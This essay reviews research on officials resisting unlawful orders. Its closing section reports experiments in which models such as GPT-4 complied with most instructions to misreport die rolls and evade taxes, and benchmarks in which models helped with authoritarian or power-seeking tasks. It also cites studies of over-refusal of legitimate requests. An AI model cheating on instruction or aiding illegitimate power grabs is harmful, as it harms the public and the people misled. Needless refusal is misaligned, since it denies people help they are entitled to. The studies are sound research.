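Some officials may hide their willingness to disobey even in an anonymous survey. Lobo, Marinho and colleagues (2025) tried to get around this in *Bureaucrats' willingness to resist democratic backsliding*, using list experiments with 557 Brazilian treasury attorneys. In a list experiment, participants see several statements and report only how many apply to them. A random half also see a sensitive one. If the average count is 2.0 without the sensitive statement and 2.4 with it, that statement applies to about 40% of people, but nobody has had to admit to it. Many of the attorneys were willing to shirk undemocratic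 orders. Fewer were willing to sabotage them, and those who were more often had no political appointment and saw their role as autonomous.

Brazil may not be a good guide to other countries. *Bureaucratic Resistance in Times of Democratic Backsliding* (Guedes-Neto and Peters, 2025) reports survey experiments with 942 officials in three countries. Officials in all three showed considerable willingness to resist illiberal policies, but it was highest in Brazil, lower in the United Kingdom and lowest in the United States.

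Civil servants seem more willing to oppose an undemocratic demand openly when colleagues and professional associations support them. In *The Organizational Dynamics of Bureaucratic Resistance to Undemocratic Pressures*, Silveira, Lotta and colleagues found this among 2,481 Brazilian officials, who each judged six hypothetical situations. Washington Brazil Office's *The Relationship Between Politicians and Bureaucrats During the Bolsonaro Government* describes real cases in which individuals refused to sign documents and groups within an agency or profession planned their response together, but it does not include how often either worked.

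### What American officials reported doing

For *Walking the Moral Tightrope* (2023), the sociologists Jaime Kucinskas and Yvonne Zylan conducted 127 interviews with US career officials between March 2017 and March 2020, during Trump's first term, interviewing some people more than once. They sought out senior staff and agencies in conflict with the administration, such as the Environmental Protection Agency, so resistance should be more common in their sample than in the civil service as a whole.

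Most of the officials studied disliked the administration but tried to comply, and few if any did anything extreme. Some delayed or quietly undermined initiatives, especially if they felt they had the support of colleagues or supervisors, though they seldom called this resistance. In *Civil servant exodus*, Kucinskas and Zylan report that around 80% felt a conflict between their own values, the standards of their job and what political leaders expected of them.

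In *Accounting for Institutional Limitations on Agency under Trump* (Blog of the APA, 2025), Kucinskas quotes an interview in which a senior EPA official described the usual sequence of events. When the official questioned an unusual request from the agency's head, her superiors told her that the decision was not hers to make. "Mostly we held our nose and signed," she said. She kept raising ethical questions, and her superiors soon gave some of her signing powers to someone else, much as the budget office had done with Mark Sandy.

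A manager in international affairs stopped arguing about human rights with an appointee who kept a "bad list" of career staff, because she had never seen anyone change the appointee's mind. Another official, confused by contradictory instructions, did as little as possible because it was safer. His inactivity may have slowed the administration down, but he was protecting himself and still wanted to help the appointees.

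Open dissenters were rare. According to Kucinskas, they tended to have supportive colleagues, mentors outside the office and a full life beyond work. Leaving was more common, and over a quarter of the interviewees left the government during Trump's first term. Some who stayed felt unable to leave because of student loans, family commitments or a pension they had nearly earned.

These interviews cannot provide a refusal rate for unlawful orders, because the officials were mostly describing policies they thought harmful or improper. Some of those policies were also unlawful. Kucinskas and Zylan cite New York University research on the administration's regulations, guidance documents and memos that were challenged in court. By January 2021, about three-quarters of them had been invalidated by courts or withdrawn by the government. Career staff presumably helped prepare many of these measures.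 But courts often reject a regulation because the agency skipped a required step or explained its decision badly, and an official working on the draft might not have known that it was illegal.

### Resigning in protest

Officials who resign usually do so without protesting publicly. In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck studied senior US officials who resigned between 1900 and 1970 and found that fewer than one in ten went public with their objections. They contrasted this with Britain, where a minister who resigns keeps a seat in Parliament and can keep arguing there. An American cabinet secretary who resigns has no such platform and may need former colleagues' goodwill to find another job.

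Protest resignations have become more visible under Trump. Clark (2022), in *Should We Stay or Should We Go*, counts more than 100 federal officials who resigned on principle in his first term. In *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest*, the watchdog group CREW counted 72 who resigned publicly in the early months of his second term over something they believed was illegal or would violate their oath. Over roughly the same period, 154,000 federal workers accepted the government's offer to pay them to leave, more than 2,000 for each public protester. Most of those workers had probably never received an unlawful order, so this comparison is weak evidence of how people respond to one, but it does show how easily a protest resignation could go unnoticed among ordinary departures.

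Alexandra Hall Hall, a British diplomat, resigned in 2019 because she believed her government wanted her to mislead Americans about Brexit. For *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, she later interviewed American and British officials who had faced similar choices. Several doubted that resigning changes policy. Eric Rubin, a former US ambassador, said that someone who resigns in protest may get a few days of attention and an invitation to speak at a think tank. Three US diplomats resigned publicly over the 2003 invasion of Iraq but did not stop it.

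A group of senior officials might have more influence, as the resignation threats of 2004 and 2021 showed, but organising one is hard. Miles Taylor, an official at the Department of Homeland Security, told Hall Hall that he spent six months trying to arrange a joint resignation by senior members of the first Trump administration, including the defence secretary and the White House chief of staff. He said they all "chickened out". Unlike the Justice Department officials, they were not responding to a single order with a deadline, which may have made it harder to agree on when to leave.

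Officials who stayed sometimes achieved more. Matthew Waxman, a Pentagon adviser, objected in 2004 and 2005 to the treatment of detainees in the "War on Terror" and kept pressing for changes from inside. The executive branch eventually revised some of its policies, Congress set minimum standards for treatment, and the Supreme Court ruled that part of the Geneva Conventions applied. Waxman had allies in all three branches, so his own contribution is hard to isolate. Hall Hall's formal complaint led the Foreign Office to give a career official, rather than a political adviser, final approval of its Brexit talking points, but the prime minister kept using the old ones.

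Hall Hall chose people who had struggled with their consciences, and she acknowledges that some may have improved their stories in hindsight. Their accounts are still useful for understanding motives. Carne Ross, Britain's Iraq expert at the United Nations, drafted several resignation letters before leaving in 2004. He called the delay "cowardice". He had feared that the government would destroy him and wondered whether ministers had seen intelligence he had not.

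### American troops and unlawful orders

US military law requires soldiers to disobey unlawful orders, a clearer legal duty than most civil servants have. The Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst polled 818 active-duty troops about this duty in June 2025. The Conversation's *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (2025) reports that only 9% said they would "obey any order". When asked to describe an unlawful order in their own words, 26% mentioned harming civilians.

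The troops were less firm about particular orders. Between a third and a half said they would disobey if told to shoot or starve civilians, torture prisoners or drop a nuclear bomb on a city. When the bombing question came first, 69% said they would obey, compared with 56% of troops who had first been asked to think about the duty to disobey. UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans' Support of President's Sole Authority* reports a survey the lab conducted that month with 750 veterans and serving personnel. In that survey, 44% said they would take part in the nuclear bombing of a civilian city, 42% said they would refuse and 14% gave another answer, such as that they would ask for more information.

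Stated obedience ranged from 44% to 69% for nearly the same order, so I would not use any of these figures as a prediction. Charli Carpenter, who directs the lab, says whether troops would really disobey is "a murkier question." Still, a short reminder before an operation might make some difference, since just thinking about the duty to disobey lowered stated obedience by 13 points.

Many soldiers who would avoid carrying out the order planned to do so indirectly, by asking questions, creating a diversion, deserting or "becoming violently ill". A soldier who does this may escape punishment, but his commander can treat the absence as an ordinary staffing problem. The criminologist Eva Whitehead, whose research The Conversation describes, found in real cases that refusals were most effective when soldiers defended them openly. But even indirect disobedience made it easier for others to refuse.

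### When officials resist lawful orders

Officials can use the same methods against lawful orders they dislike. Adam White, a conservative legal scholar, treats this as a constitutional problem in *Serving Two (or More) Masters* (2018). The Constitution makes the president responsible for carrying out the laws, but if his subordinates obstruct the programme he was elected on, voters cannot remove them. White describes EPA staff promising in early 2017 to resist their new leadership before it had done much, and an engineer who told a reporter that the appointed head was temporary and the staff were the real agency.

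White concedes that nobody had documented what this resistance accomplished or how many employees took part. He also cites the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who was more surprised by how much bureaucrats support presidents' programmes than by their occasional defiance. Experience in Britain supports Wilson. The Institute for Government's *Absent resignations* describes two heads of the Treasury who stayed in their posts after ministers rejected their advice on tax and financial regulation.

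The evidence for White's concern is stronger in the armed forces. Just Security's *What Do Future U.S. Generals Think About Dissent, Disobedience, and Resignation?* reports a 2020 and 2021 survey of 221 officers at three US war colleges. The officers considered orders that were lawful but arguably immoral, such as interning citizens from "high-threat countries" after the Supreme Court had approved it.

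| Response to a lawful but immoral order | Share of officers |
|---|---|
| Would go around the chain of command to change the outcome | 66% |
| If resigning, would prefer to do it quietly | 53% |
| Would support slowing the order to a crawl | 35% |
| Would disobey, then resign publicly or wait to be fired | 15% |

About 87% thought top commanders could sometimes disobey a lawful order they considered immoral or unwise and still be loyal to a higher good. Few Americans would want an officer to help intern people for their national origin, but an officer who wrongly believed an election had been stolen could use the same reasoning to defy the winner. Just Security also describes a US ambassador who misled his own department about how many American troops were in Syria, so that the number appeared to be within a White House limit. He was frustrating a lawful policy, and elected leaders could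 not respond because they did not know.

### Nou's conditions for disobedience

The legal scholar Jennifer Nou offers a partial answer to White in *Civil Servant Disobedience* (2019). She accepts that disobedience by career staff is very hard to justify, and compares it to civil disobedience by private citizens. Michael Herz, reviewing her article for Jotwell, an online law journal, sets out five conditions:

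- Political appointees have stopped listening, so information and expertise no longer reach them from below.
- The official has already tried every internal remedy that had some chance of working.
- The official acts only on matters within his or her expertise and follows the norms of the profession.
- The official accepts the legal consequences.
- The order clearly violates an important value, above all legality, though scientific integrity or morality can also count.

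Nou defends only disobedience that is open and sincere. The ambassador's false troop figures would not qualify, and neither would any form of sabotage in the Brazilian survey, because the questions specified that officials would act "in private". Few officials seem to practise the kind of resistance she defends, and her argument does not justify the stalling and leaking that worry White most.

Herz thinks the conditions should also consider how serious the violation is, because a clear breach of the law can be trivial. He suggests requiring disobedience to be proportionate to the wrong, and asks whether officials sometimes have a duty to disobey, not just permission. A critic could also say that an official who objects should resign instead. Nou replies that resigning can hurt the government as well as the official, but she admits that open disobedience may provoke a president into a crackdown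 that damages agencies for years.

### Unlawful or merely unwelcome?

Most of these studies don't distinguish unlawful orders from merely unwelcome ones. The Brazilian survey described policies as "against the interest of the public", a phrase an official could apply to an illegal payment or to a lawful cut in pensions. Studies of "undemocratic" or "illiberal" policies come closer to measuring resistance to unlawful orders, but a leader can undermine a democracy through valid legislation, as happened in Germany with the decrees of 1933. High willingness to resist in such a survey could therefore reassure people who fear a lawless president and alarm those who fear an unaccountable bureaucracy.

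In the two American military surveys, 15 per cent of the war-college officers said they would disobey orders described as lawful, while between a third and a half of the troops said they would disobey orders that were mostly clear crimes. The difference in legality could explain this gap, but so could the officers' much higher rank, their option of resigning, or the fact that they considered less extreme acts than shooting or starving civilians.

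The Human Security Lab came closest to isolating the effect of legality. When its researchers reminded troops that shooting civilians violates international law, willingness to disobey rose by eight percentage points. The order was equally cruel with or without the reminder, so the increase suggests that the law itself has some influence. The increase probably understates that influence, because many of the troops must already have known that shooting civilians was illegal. An official deciding whether to approve a tax audit or withhold a grant may have no intuition about whether it is legal, so a clear statement from a lawyer or a judge could matter more.

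## Estimating the orders never given because refusal was expected

A president who expects the tax commissioner to refuse an illegal audit may never ask for one, leaving no refusal for an interviewer or historian to record. Counts of refusals miss every such case, so they could badly understate how much officials restrain leaders. They could also be about right, if leaders hold back for other reasons.

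Carl Friedrich, a political scientist at Harvard, called the general idea the "rule of anticipated reactions" in 1937. One person can influence another without any visible act, because the other adjusts in advance to the reaction he expects. Friedrich's example was the British Foreign Office. Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official there, could name only one dispute, over Venezuela, in which public opinion had forced the office to change its policy. Friedrich replied that officials there discussed almost daily how Parliament and the public would react to a move. Because they had already avoided policies that would cause an outcry, they seldom had to reverse one.

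### When a leader gives the order

Suppose a leader gains *B* if officials carry out an order and loses *C* if they refuse. The loss might include a damaging resignation letter or an investigation by the legislature. If the chance of compliance is *p*, the order is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* to him on average, so he should give it only when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If an executive would gain as much from success as he would lose from a refusal, he needs a chance of success above 50% to justify giving the order. If a refusal would hurt him four times as much as success would help him, he needs more than 80%.

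Suppose *B* equals *C* and the leader considers 100 unlawful orders. Forty have a 90% chance of compliance, so he gives those, and officials carry out 36 and stop four. The other 60 have only a 20% chance, so he never gives them. A historian with a complete record of the orders given would find that officials stopped 10% of them.

The number of orders the officials prevented depends on how many a fully obedient staff would have carried out. If only fear of refusal kept the leader from giving the 60 orders, an obedient staff would have carried out all 100 instead of 36, so the officials prevented 64. If courts, voters or the leader's own respect for the law would have prevented the 60 anyway, an obedient staff would have carried out 40, so the officials prevented four. The visible record is the same in both cases. More generally, if fear of refusal was decisive for a fraction *f* of the 60,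 the officials prevented 4 + 60*f* orders.

Recorded refusals can also rise as the prospect of refusal deters fewer orders. Suppose refusals come to do the leader little harm, because he can dismiss the official the next day and his supporters do not mind. Once *C* falls below a quarter of *B*, he will give all 100 orders. He will also give all 100 if *B* and *C* stay equal but he appoints more willing staff, who have a 60% chance of complying with each of the 60 riskier orders.

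| Situation | Orders given | Carried out | Stopped | Share of given orders stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40 | 36 | 4 | 10% |
| Refusal costs the leader little | 100 | 48 | 52 | 52% |
| More willing staff | 100 | 72 | 28 | 28% |

In both new situations, officials carry out more unlawful orders, yet refusal looks more effective than before. The 2025 Justice Department resignations could therefore mean that prosecutors had become braver, or that their superiors had begun giving orders that earlier leaders would have withheld.

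The example assumes that leaders correctly predict whether officials will refuse. People who predicted the results of Milgram's experiment and the Dutch student experiment expected far more refusal than occurred. A leader who made the same mistake would hold back orders that his officials would have carried out. His caution would protect the public only until he gave one of those orders and saw his officials obey it.

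### Plans that leaders dropped or moved

The most direct evidence is a private record of a leader dropping an unlawful plan and explaining why. One such record is the diary of Germany's finance minister, Lutz Schwerin von Krosigk, which describes a cabinet meeting on 2 December 1932, two months before Hitler took office. The day before, Chancellor Franz von Papen had proposed that the government send parliament home indefinitely, in breach of the constitution, and use force against anyone who resisted. President Hindenburg was willing. At the meeting, Eugen Ott, an officer from the defence ministry, told the cabinet about a war game in which the army and police could not hold the country against the Nazis and Communists together.

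Hindenburg gave up the plan and replaced Papen with the defence minister, Kurt von Schleicher. Ott's warning was more about the forces' strength than their willingness, and Schleicher had a reason to make it pessimistic because he wanted Papen out. Still, Hindenburg abandoned an unlawful order because he expected the people who had to carry it out to fail.

Other records show leaders holding back because they feared losing public support, rather than because they expected officials to refuse. In August 1941 some Nazi officials wanted to hang Bishop Galen for his sermon against the killing of patients. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, warned that the regime would then lose the support of the people of Münster for the rest of the war. Hitler postponed his revenge until after the war, which he expected to win.

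After the 2020 election, Trump's advisers put their proposal to seize voting machines in writing as draft executive orders for the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security, according to New York Times reporting quoted by Election Law Blog. Trump signed neither order. The White House counsel and the attorney general had rejected the idea because it had no legal basis, according to Particle News' *Trump Says He Regrets Not Ordering National Guard to Seize Voting Machines*.

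In January 2026 a reporter reminded Trump that he had not used the National Guard to seize ballot boxes, and he answered, "I should have." Asked whether it would be an option, he said he doubted the Guard was "sophisticated enough" to detect cheating (Senate Democrats, *Transcript President Trump Speaks with Reporters from the New York Times*, 2026). He did not mention refusal. His senior advisers' objections probably helped stop the draft orders, but nothing in the exchange shows that he expected soldiers to disobey.

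The reason an order was never given is even harder to determine when no draft of it exists. After McGahn did not pass on the order to remove Mueller, Trump never gave it to Rosenstein directly. He may have expected Rosenstein to refuse, or he may have lost interest.

Officials' readiness to refuse can deter a leader only if he knows about it. Ingber's case studies include Defense Secretary James Schlesinger's effort to constrain the use of force in Nixon's last days as president. Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before acting on unusual orders from the White House. No such order came, but the instruction cannot explain why, because Schlesinger had kept it from Nixon.

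A leader who expects officials to refuse an order may also give the job to someone else. Nixon's aides used the Plumbers instead of the FBI, so the expected refusal changed who committed the burglary but did not prevent it.

### Draft orders that presidents never signed

Unsigned executive orders come closer to a complete list. An executive order is a president's written directive to the executive branch, and the budget office normally sends a draft to the agencies concerned before the president signs it. For his book *By Executive Order*, the political scientist Andrew Rudalevige studied a random sample of 544 of the nearly 5,850 orders issued from 1937 to 2004. He also found 237 unissued drafts in the budget office's archives. The most common reason they went unissued was "bureaucratic dissent", which accounted for 37.1%, or about 88 drafts, according to Notice & Comment's *The Role of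 Federal Agencies in Presidential Administration*.

If the same share applied to the 60 withheld orders in the example, officials would have prevented about 26 orders in total, instead of four or 64. This is only an illustration, because most of Rudalevige's drafts were presumably lawful, and officials might object more often to unlawful ones. The officials in his study had also voiced their objections. The archives are unlikely to contain ideas that presidents gave up before anyone wrote a draft, which are the purest cases of anticipated refusal.

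Not every draft began with something the president wanted. Departments and agencies did most of the writing for about six in ten of the orders that presidents issued. The legal scholar Tara Leigh Grove, who interviewed White House officials from four administrations, found that presidents usually see only the final version. Some of the 88 drafts may have been dropped because two departments disagreed, without the president hearing of them.

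Even when the president wanted a drafted order, it can be unclear why it was never issued. Selin points out in *Reconsidering Agencies as Active Participants in Theories of Political Control* that an unissued order may come from a well-run administration that weeds out bad proposals, or from a president who failed to win over important agencies. The unsigned draft in the archive is the same in either case.

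### What leaders spend on obedience

A leader who expected everyone to obey would have little reason to purge officials or test their loyalty. In the example, the leader gains nothing from the 60 orders he withholds. If his staff complied 90% of the time, each order would be worth 0.9*B* − 0.1*B* = 0.8*B* on average, or 48*B* for all 60, so he should be willing to give up a lot to get such staff.

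Dictators sometimes accept a weaker army to get a more loyal one. In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, the political scientist Jack Paine models a ruler who worries that his soldiers may stage a coup or stand aside during an uprising. A competent army often survives a change of regime, so it has less reason to fight for the ruler. Paine concludes that rulers put competence first only in narrow circumstances, because a competent army stays loyal only against a radical movement that threatens the whole elite.

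Purges have other purposes too, such as rewarding supporters and pushing through lawful policies. Efforts to secure loyalty therefore show that a leader worries about obedience, but not that he has unlawful orders in mind. Looking at which officials he removes helps distinguish these motives. In his first week back in office, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside departments and have no part in making policy. A judge later found that he had broken the law requiring notice to Congress, but did not reinstate them. In the model, removing a watchdog lowers *C* because a refusal is less likely to lead to an investigation.

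Governments can also leave officials in place and use someone else. In *Civil Dissent and Repression*, Koren and Mukherjee (2021) found that regular security forces and auxiliaries such as militias complement each other. Governments often use the regular forces against violent riots and the auxiliaries against nonviolent campaigns. Koren and Mukherjee attribute this to governments wanting to avoid a visible link to the violence. Governments would have that reason to use auxiliaries even if the police were willing to attack peaceful crowds, so the pattern is not clear evidence that they expected the police to refuse.

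### Before and after job protections weaken

If fear of refusal holds back many unlawful orders, we would expect leaders to give more of them once officials become easier to dismiss. The changes to US job protections in 2026 will eventually offer a test. In *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026*, Crews (2026) counts 225 executive orders by Trump in 2025 alone, compared with 220 in his whole first term, which at first sight looks like an early result.

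But the increase came before the new job category took effect and before the *Slaughter* ruling. Trump's allies also had four years to prepare drafts. The number of executive orders is a poor measure of how many were unlawful. A better measure would be the number of actions each year that courts ruled illegal in final decisions, adjusted for how many people sued, though those decisions can take years.

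No published study seems to have made this comparison for unlawful orders. The American states might be a better place to try it, since Georgia ended job protection for newly hired state employees in 1996 and Florida ended it for thousands of managers in 2001, while many other states kept it. Researchers could compare how often courts ruled against governors in the two groups of states before and after these changes.

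The closest evidence is Gotbaum and O'Keefe's example of the Social Security employees who feared dismissal, but it concerns how officials behaved rather than what leaders decided. Leaders who notice officials complying out of fear have a reason to ask for more, though a single episode cannot show that they do.

### Models of leaders who depend on agents

The threshold model takes the chance of compliance as given. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, explain it through officials' fear of later punishment. In their model, a ruler chooses a policy, and officials then decide how much effort to put into it. Those who work on an illegal policy may lose their careers or liberty if the ruler falls. But the harder they all work, the less likely he is to fall, so each official's risk depends on what the others do.

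In a numerical example, officials put 2 units of effort into a legal policy. An illegal policy has two stable outcomes under the same law and penalties. If officials expect one another to work hard, each puts in 1.876 units and faces about a 3% chance of punishment. If they expect little effort from one another, each puts in only 0.592 units and the chance of punishment rises to about 84%.

Suppose the ruler's favourite policy lies 1.2 units beyond the legal limit. His satisfaction equals the officials' effort minus the distance between the policy he chooses and the one he wants. If he stays at the legal limit, the officials' effort is 2 and his satisfaction is 2 − 1.2 = 0.8. If he chooses his favourite policy, his satisfaction is 1.876 when officials work hard and 0.592 when they make little effort. He therefore breaks the law in the first case and obeys it in the second, even though no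 official has refused an order.

Dragu and Polborn also consider officials who tolerate small violations. If these officials work hard as long as the ruler exceeds the limit by no more than 0.2 units, his best choice is to exceed it by exactly 0.2, which gives him 1.876 − 1 = 0.876. Expected foot-dragging makes the violation smaller but doesn't prevent it. An observer would see an unlawful order that officials readily obeyed, but not the larger violation they had deterred.

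Comparing countries is difficult because a country with harsh penalties for officials could have more illegal orders than a country with mild penalties, if its officials expect one another to comply.

In *Collective Action and Constraints on Repression at the Endgame*, Dragu and Lupu (2018) apply similar reasoning to leaders who face strong opposition movements. If agents believe other agents will disobey, the leader can expect disobedience and is less likely to order repression. In their model, this restraint has the most potential in regimes between democracy and dictatorship.

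Fear of disobedience can also make a leader more violent. *Repressive agent defections* (2019) models agents who are unsure how likely the leader is to lose power. He may order repression to look more secure, so that they do not desert him. The simple threshold model leaves this out because it assumes the order has no effect on the agents' loyalty.

*Divided loyalty* (Johnson and Margulies, 2025) tested whether leaders hold back orders they expect soldiers to resist, using data on more than 36,000 days of protest in 168 countries between 1997 and 2015. It found no evidence that conscription made violence less likely or discouraged governments from deploying soldiers. Governments with conscript armies were more likely to deploy soldiers. Many researchers expect conscripts to be reluctant to attack protesters, because they have closer ties to the rest of society than professional soldiers do,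 and leaders should then be reluctant to send them.

This is the strongest statistical evidence against a deterrent effect. But if conscripts obey as readily as other soldiers, leaders have no reason to fear their refusal, and the study cannot show how leaders treat soldiers who would refuse. Some of the extra deployments may also be responses to more threatening protests. According to Cebul and Grewal's *Military Conscription and Nonviolent Resistance* (2022), activists expect conscripts to hold back, which may embolden protesters facing conscript armies.

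### What would count against the effect

A sceptic can object that an invisible effect can explain anything. If a leader gives few unlawful orders, officials must have deterred him, and if he gives many, they must have been weak that year. The claim is worth making only if some findings would count against it, such as these:

- Private records of abandoned plans regularly mention judges, voters or cost, but hardly ever the people who would have had to carry out the plan.
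- Leaders who replace independent officials with loyal ones do not then give more unlawful orders, although the courts and the legislature have not changed.
- Leaders give doubtful orders to well-protected officials as readily as to people they can dismiss.
- Leaders' predictions of who will refuse are no better than chance.

Researchers have not tested most of these systematically. The few documented cases make both ends of the range in the example look unlikely as a general rule. Papen's plan shows that leaders drop some unlawful orders because they expect that others would fail to carry them out, and Galen's survival shows that they drop others for unrelated reasons. The evidence does not yet support a specific estimate between the two ends.

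It is also hard to tell whether a president held back an order because he feared the courts or because he expected officials to refuse. If Ingber is right that officials draw their strength from other institutions, a tax commissioner may refuse partly because he expects a judge to back him, and the president may fear both. The officials' own contribution should be largest where a court would rule too late to stop the action, as with a secret wiretap or a missile strike, because the president may then have only his own staff's reaction to fear.

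## Experiments giving people and AI systems the same improper instructions

A president who fears how his staff will react to an order could give the work to software instead. How much protection the public would lose depends partly on whether the software refuses as often as people do. Researchers have tested this by giving people and AI systems the same dishonest instructions.

### Die rolls and tax returns

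*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a task in which people watch ten die rolls on a screen, report the results and earn one cent for each point they report. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report paid 35 cents and a report of ten sixes paid 60.

For the comparison, 390 people acted as principals, who gave the orders. Each wrote one instruction for a person and one for a chatbot on how to report the rolls. Another 975 people acted as agents and carried out four instructions each. Agents were paid for one of the four, picked at random. They earned five cents for every roll they reported as the principal wanted, so refusing to cheat could cost them up to 50 cents. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, received the same instructions. Neither the human agents nor GPT-4 was told whether the principal had written an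 instruction for a person or a chatbot.

When asked to report ten sixes regardless of what the dice showed, 42% of people complied, compared with 93% for GPT-4, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a research summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.

The second task was closer to something an official might handle. Principals earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their earnings, knowing that 35% of the declared amount would go to the Red Cross as a tax. They again wrote instructions, and the agents, 869 people and several AI models, filled in the declarations. When the principal wanted to declare nothing, the agents responded as follows.

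| What the agent declared | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| All the income | 35% | 35% |
| Part of it | 39% | 4% |
| None of it | 26% | 61% |

People and GPT-4 were equally likely to refuse outright. They differed because many people cheated less than the principal wanted, which in a government would count as "delayed or narrowed". Some may have misread the instruction, but others probably settled on an amount of cheating they found acceptable. People also departed from honest instructions more often than GPT-4 did. When the principal wanted to declare all the income, 10% of people declared only part of it, compared with 4% for GPT-4.

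The human agents were anonymous members of the public who risked a dollar at most. Like Milgram's participants, they had no career to lose and no colleagues or lawyers to consult, so officials might refuse more or less often than they did. The harm was also small, and people might refuse more often if obeying would send someone to prison.

### Setting a goal instead of giving an order

People who delegated sought more cheating when they did not have to request it explicitly. In an earlier experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people either reported the die rolls themselves or delegated the reporting to a simple program.

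| How people reported the rolls | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Picked example data for the program to imitate | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Milgram's participants rarely gave severe shocks when they could choose the level themselves, but the program with the dial responded to a vague goal with false reports every time. Software like this would let a leader get an improper result without ordering anyone to produce it.

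Principals were more restrained when they had to write instructions in ordinary language, and about a quarter asked for some cheating. In the die-roll task, they asked for no more cheating from machines than from people. The difference was small in the tax task, where on average they wanted machines to declare 83% of income and people 85%.

In another experiment, principals could choose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. A leader choosing software for an unlawful task could select for dishonesty in the same way.

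### Telling the machine not to cheat

Köbis and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. In the die-roll task, Llama complied with 79% of the requests for full cheating and the other two with 98%.

The researchers then tried three warnings: a general reminder about honesty, a reminder that misreporting the rolls was dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting them. They put each warning either in the standing instructions an organisation gives a model or at the end of the principal's message. In the die-roll task, any of these warnings made GPT-4 mostly honest. The three newer models usually kept cheating unless the principal's message ended with the outright ban.

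A principal who wants to cheat will not add that ban. An agency's legal department would more naturally put its rules in the standing instructions, where such rules worked less well. The warnings generally worked better in the tax task, perhaps because the models' training had covered tax evasion.

All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so these percentages are a poor guide to the systems a government could buy now.

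### Newer models and requests for power

Tests from 2026 resemble unlawful government orders more closely, though they have no human comparison group. In *The Dictatorship Eval*, the political scientist Hall gave five models 138 scenarios based on authoritarian methods, such as mass surveillance and strategic disinformation. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%.

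All five models almost always complied when the task was a routine change to software that plainly served an authoritarian purpose. Milgram's participants also showed little resistance to supporting tasks, so a model that refuses only blatant requests would provide no check on much of a government's work.

Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, reports that Anthropic now uses his scenarios to train and evaluate its models, and that newer models do better on them. The improvement may not carry over to unfamiliar requests, so Hall wants future scenarios kept secret.

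*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 American and Chinese models on requests for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's. On average, the models refused 23.6% of requests to take power from another party. The rate was 13.8% when the other party was an individual and 41.3% when it was a whole society. Across all requests in the test, individual models' refusal rates ranged from almost zero to about a third. The requests did not mention unlawful methods, so many could have described ordinary politics, and a model that helped was not necessarily obeying an improper order. The models were also tested with step-by-step reasoning switched off, which might have changed some answers.

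Two other tests found widespread compliance. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) found that 7 of 12 models were so compliant that a user could exploit them. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) found that most of the 17 models tested would at least sometimes help with authoritarian states' propaganda operations abroad.

A model's readiness to refuse can also change from one version to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did worse than Opus 5 in extended conversations about surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. This could matter in government, where an official can tell the model that lawyers have approved an instruction.

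### Refusals that protect the powerful

A high refusal rate is not always a safeguard. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested 18 model configurations on requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models refused 75.4% of them. In most cases they discussed the reasons for doubting the rule, but they often still refused to help. Such a model might refuse to help a citizen evade a usurper's decree.

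Governments can also influence what models refuse. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese models were much more likely to refuse a political request about China than an identical one about a foreign or fictional country. They also resisted helping people organise, even for a peaceful pro-government rally. The study cannot prove that Chinese regulation caused these refusals, but they match what Chinese censors are known to suppress. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) warns that products built on many major models could spread such restrictions to other countries.

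### Obedience by default

O'Keefe and colleagues expect AI systems in the executive branch to obey the president and his senior officials unless the law requires otherwise. Their argument is about what a government would ask for, so it does not depend on how today's chatbots behave. An agency buying software to process its cases will want it to follow instructions. They accept that this could make government more efficient and more responsive to voters.

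They also expect these AI systems to keep secrets, because the government will insist on secrecy. Leaks by employees exposed the Pentagon Papers and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. If software does not leak, officials have a reason to give it their most controversial work. It may also finish that work before a judge can intervene.

Some developers have published rules that conflict with this default. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic compares the models directly with officials. It argues that seizures of power have historically needed many people's cooperation, and that replacing those people with AI could remove a check. It wants Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic makes the request. Martorell and colleagues note that under OpenAI's rules, its models should not erode participation in civic life.

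Hall's results suggest that developers' rules have some effect on how AI systems respond to direct requests. The effect is limited, though, because Claude and GPT-5.4 both helped with software that those rules should have led them to question.

### Who could change the rules

Developers can change these rules. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same underlying model with different safeguards. It gives vetted customers looser limits on biology and will soon do the same for cybersecurity. It also makes "helpful-only" versions without safeguards during development. Anthropic could therefore supply a more obedient model without building one from scratch, though none of this shows that it would help a president break the law. Hall points out that if the head of an AI company could alter a model at will, tests of the public version would not reveal this.

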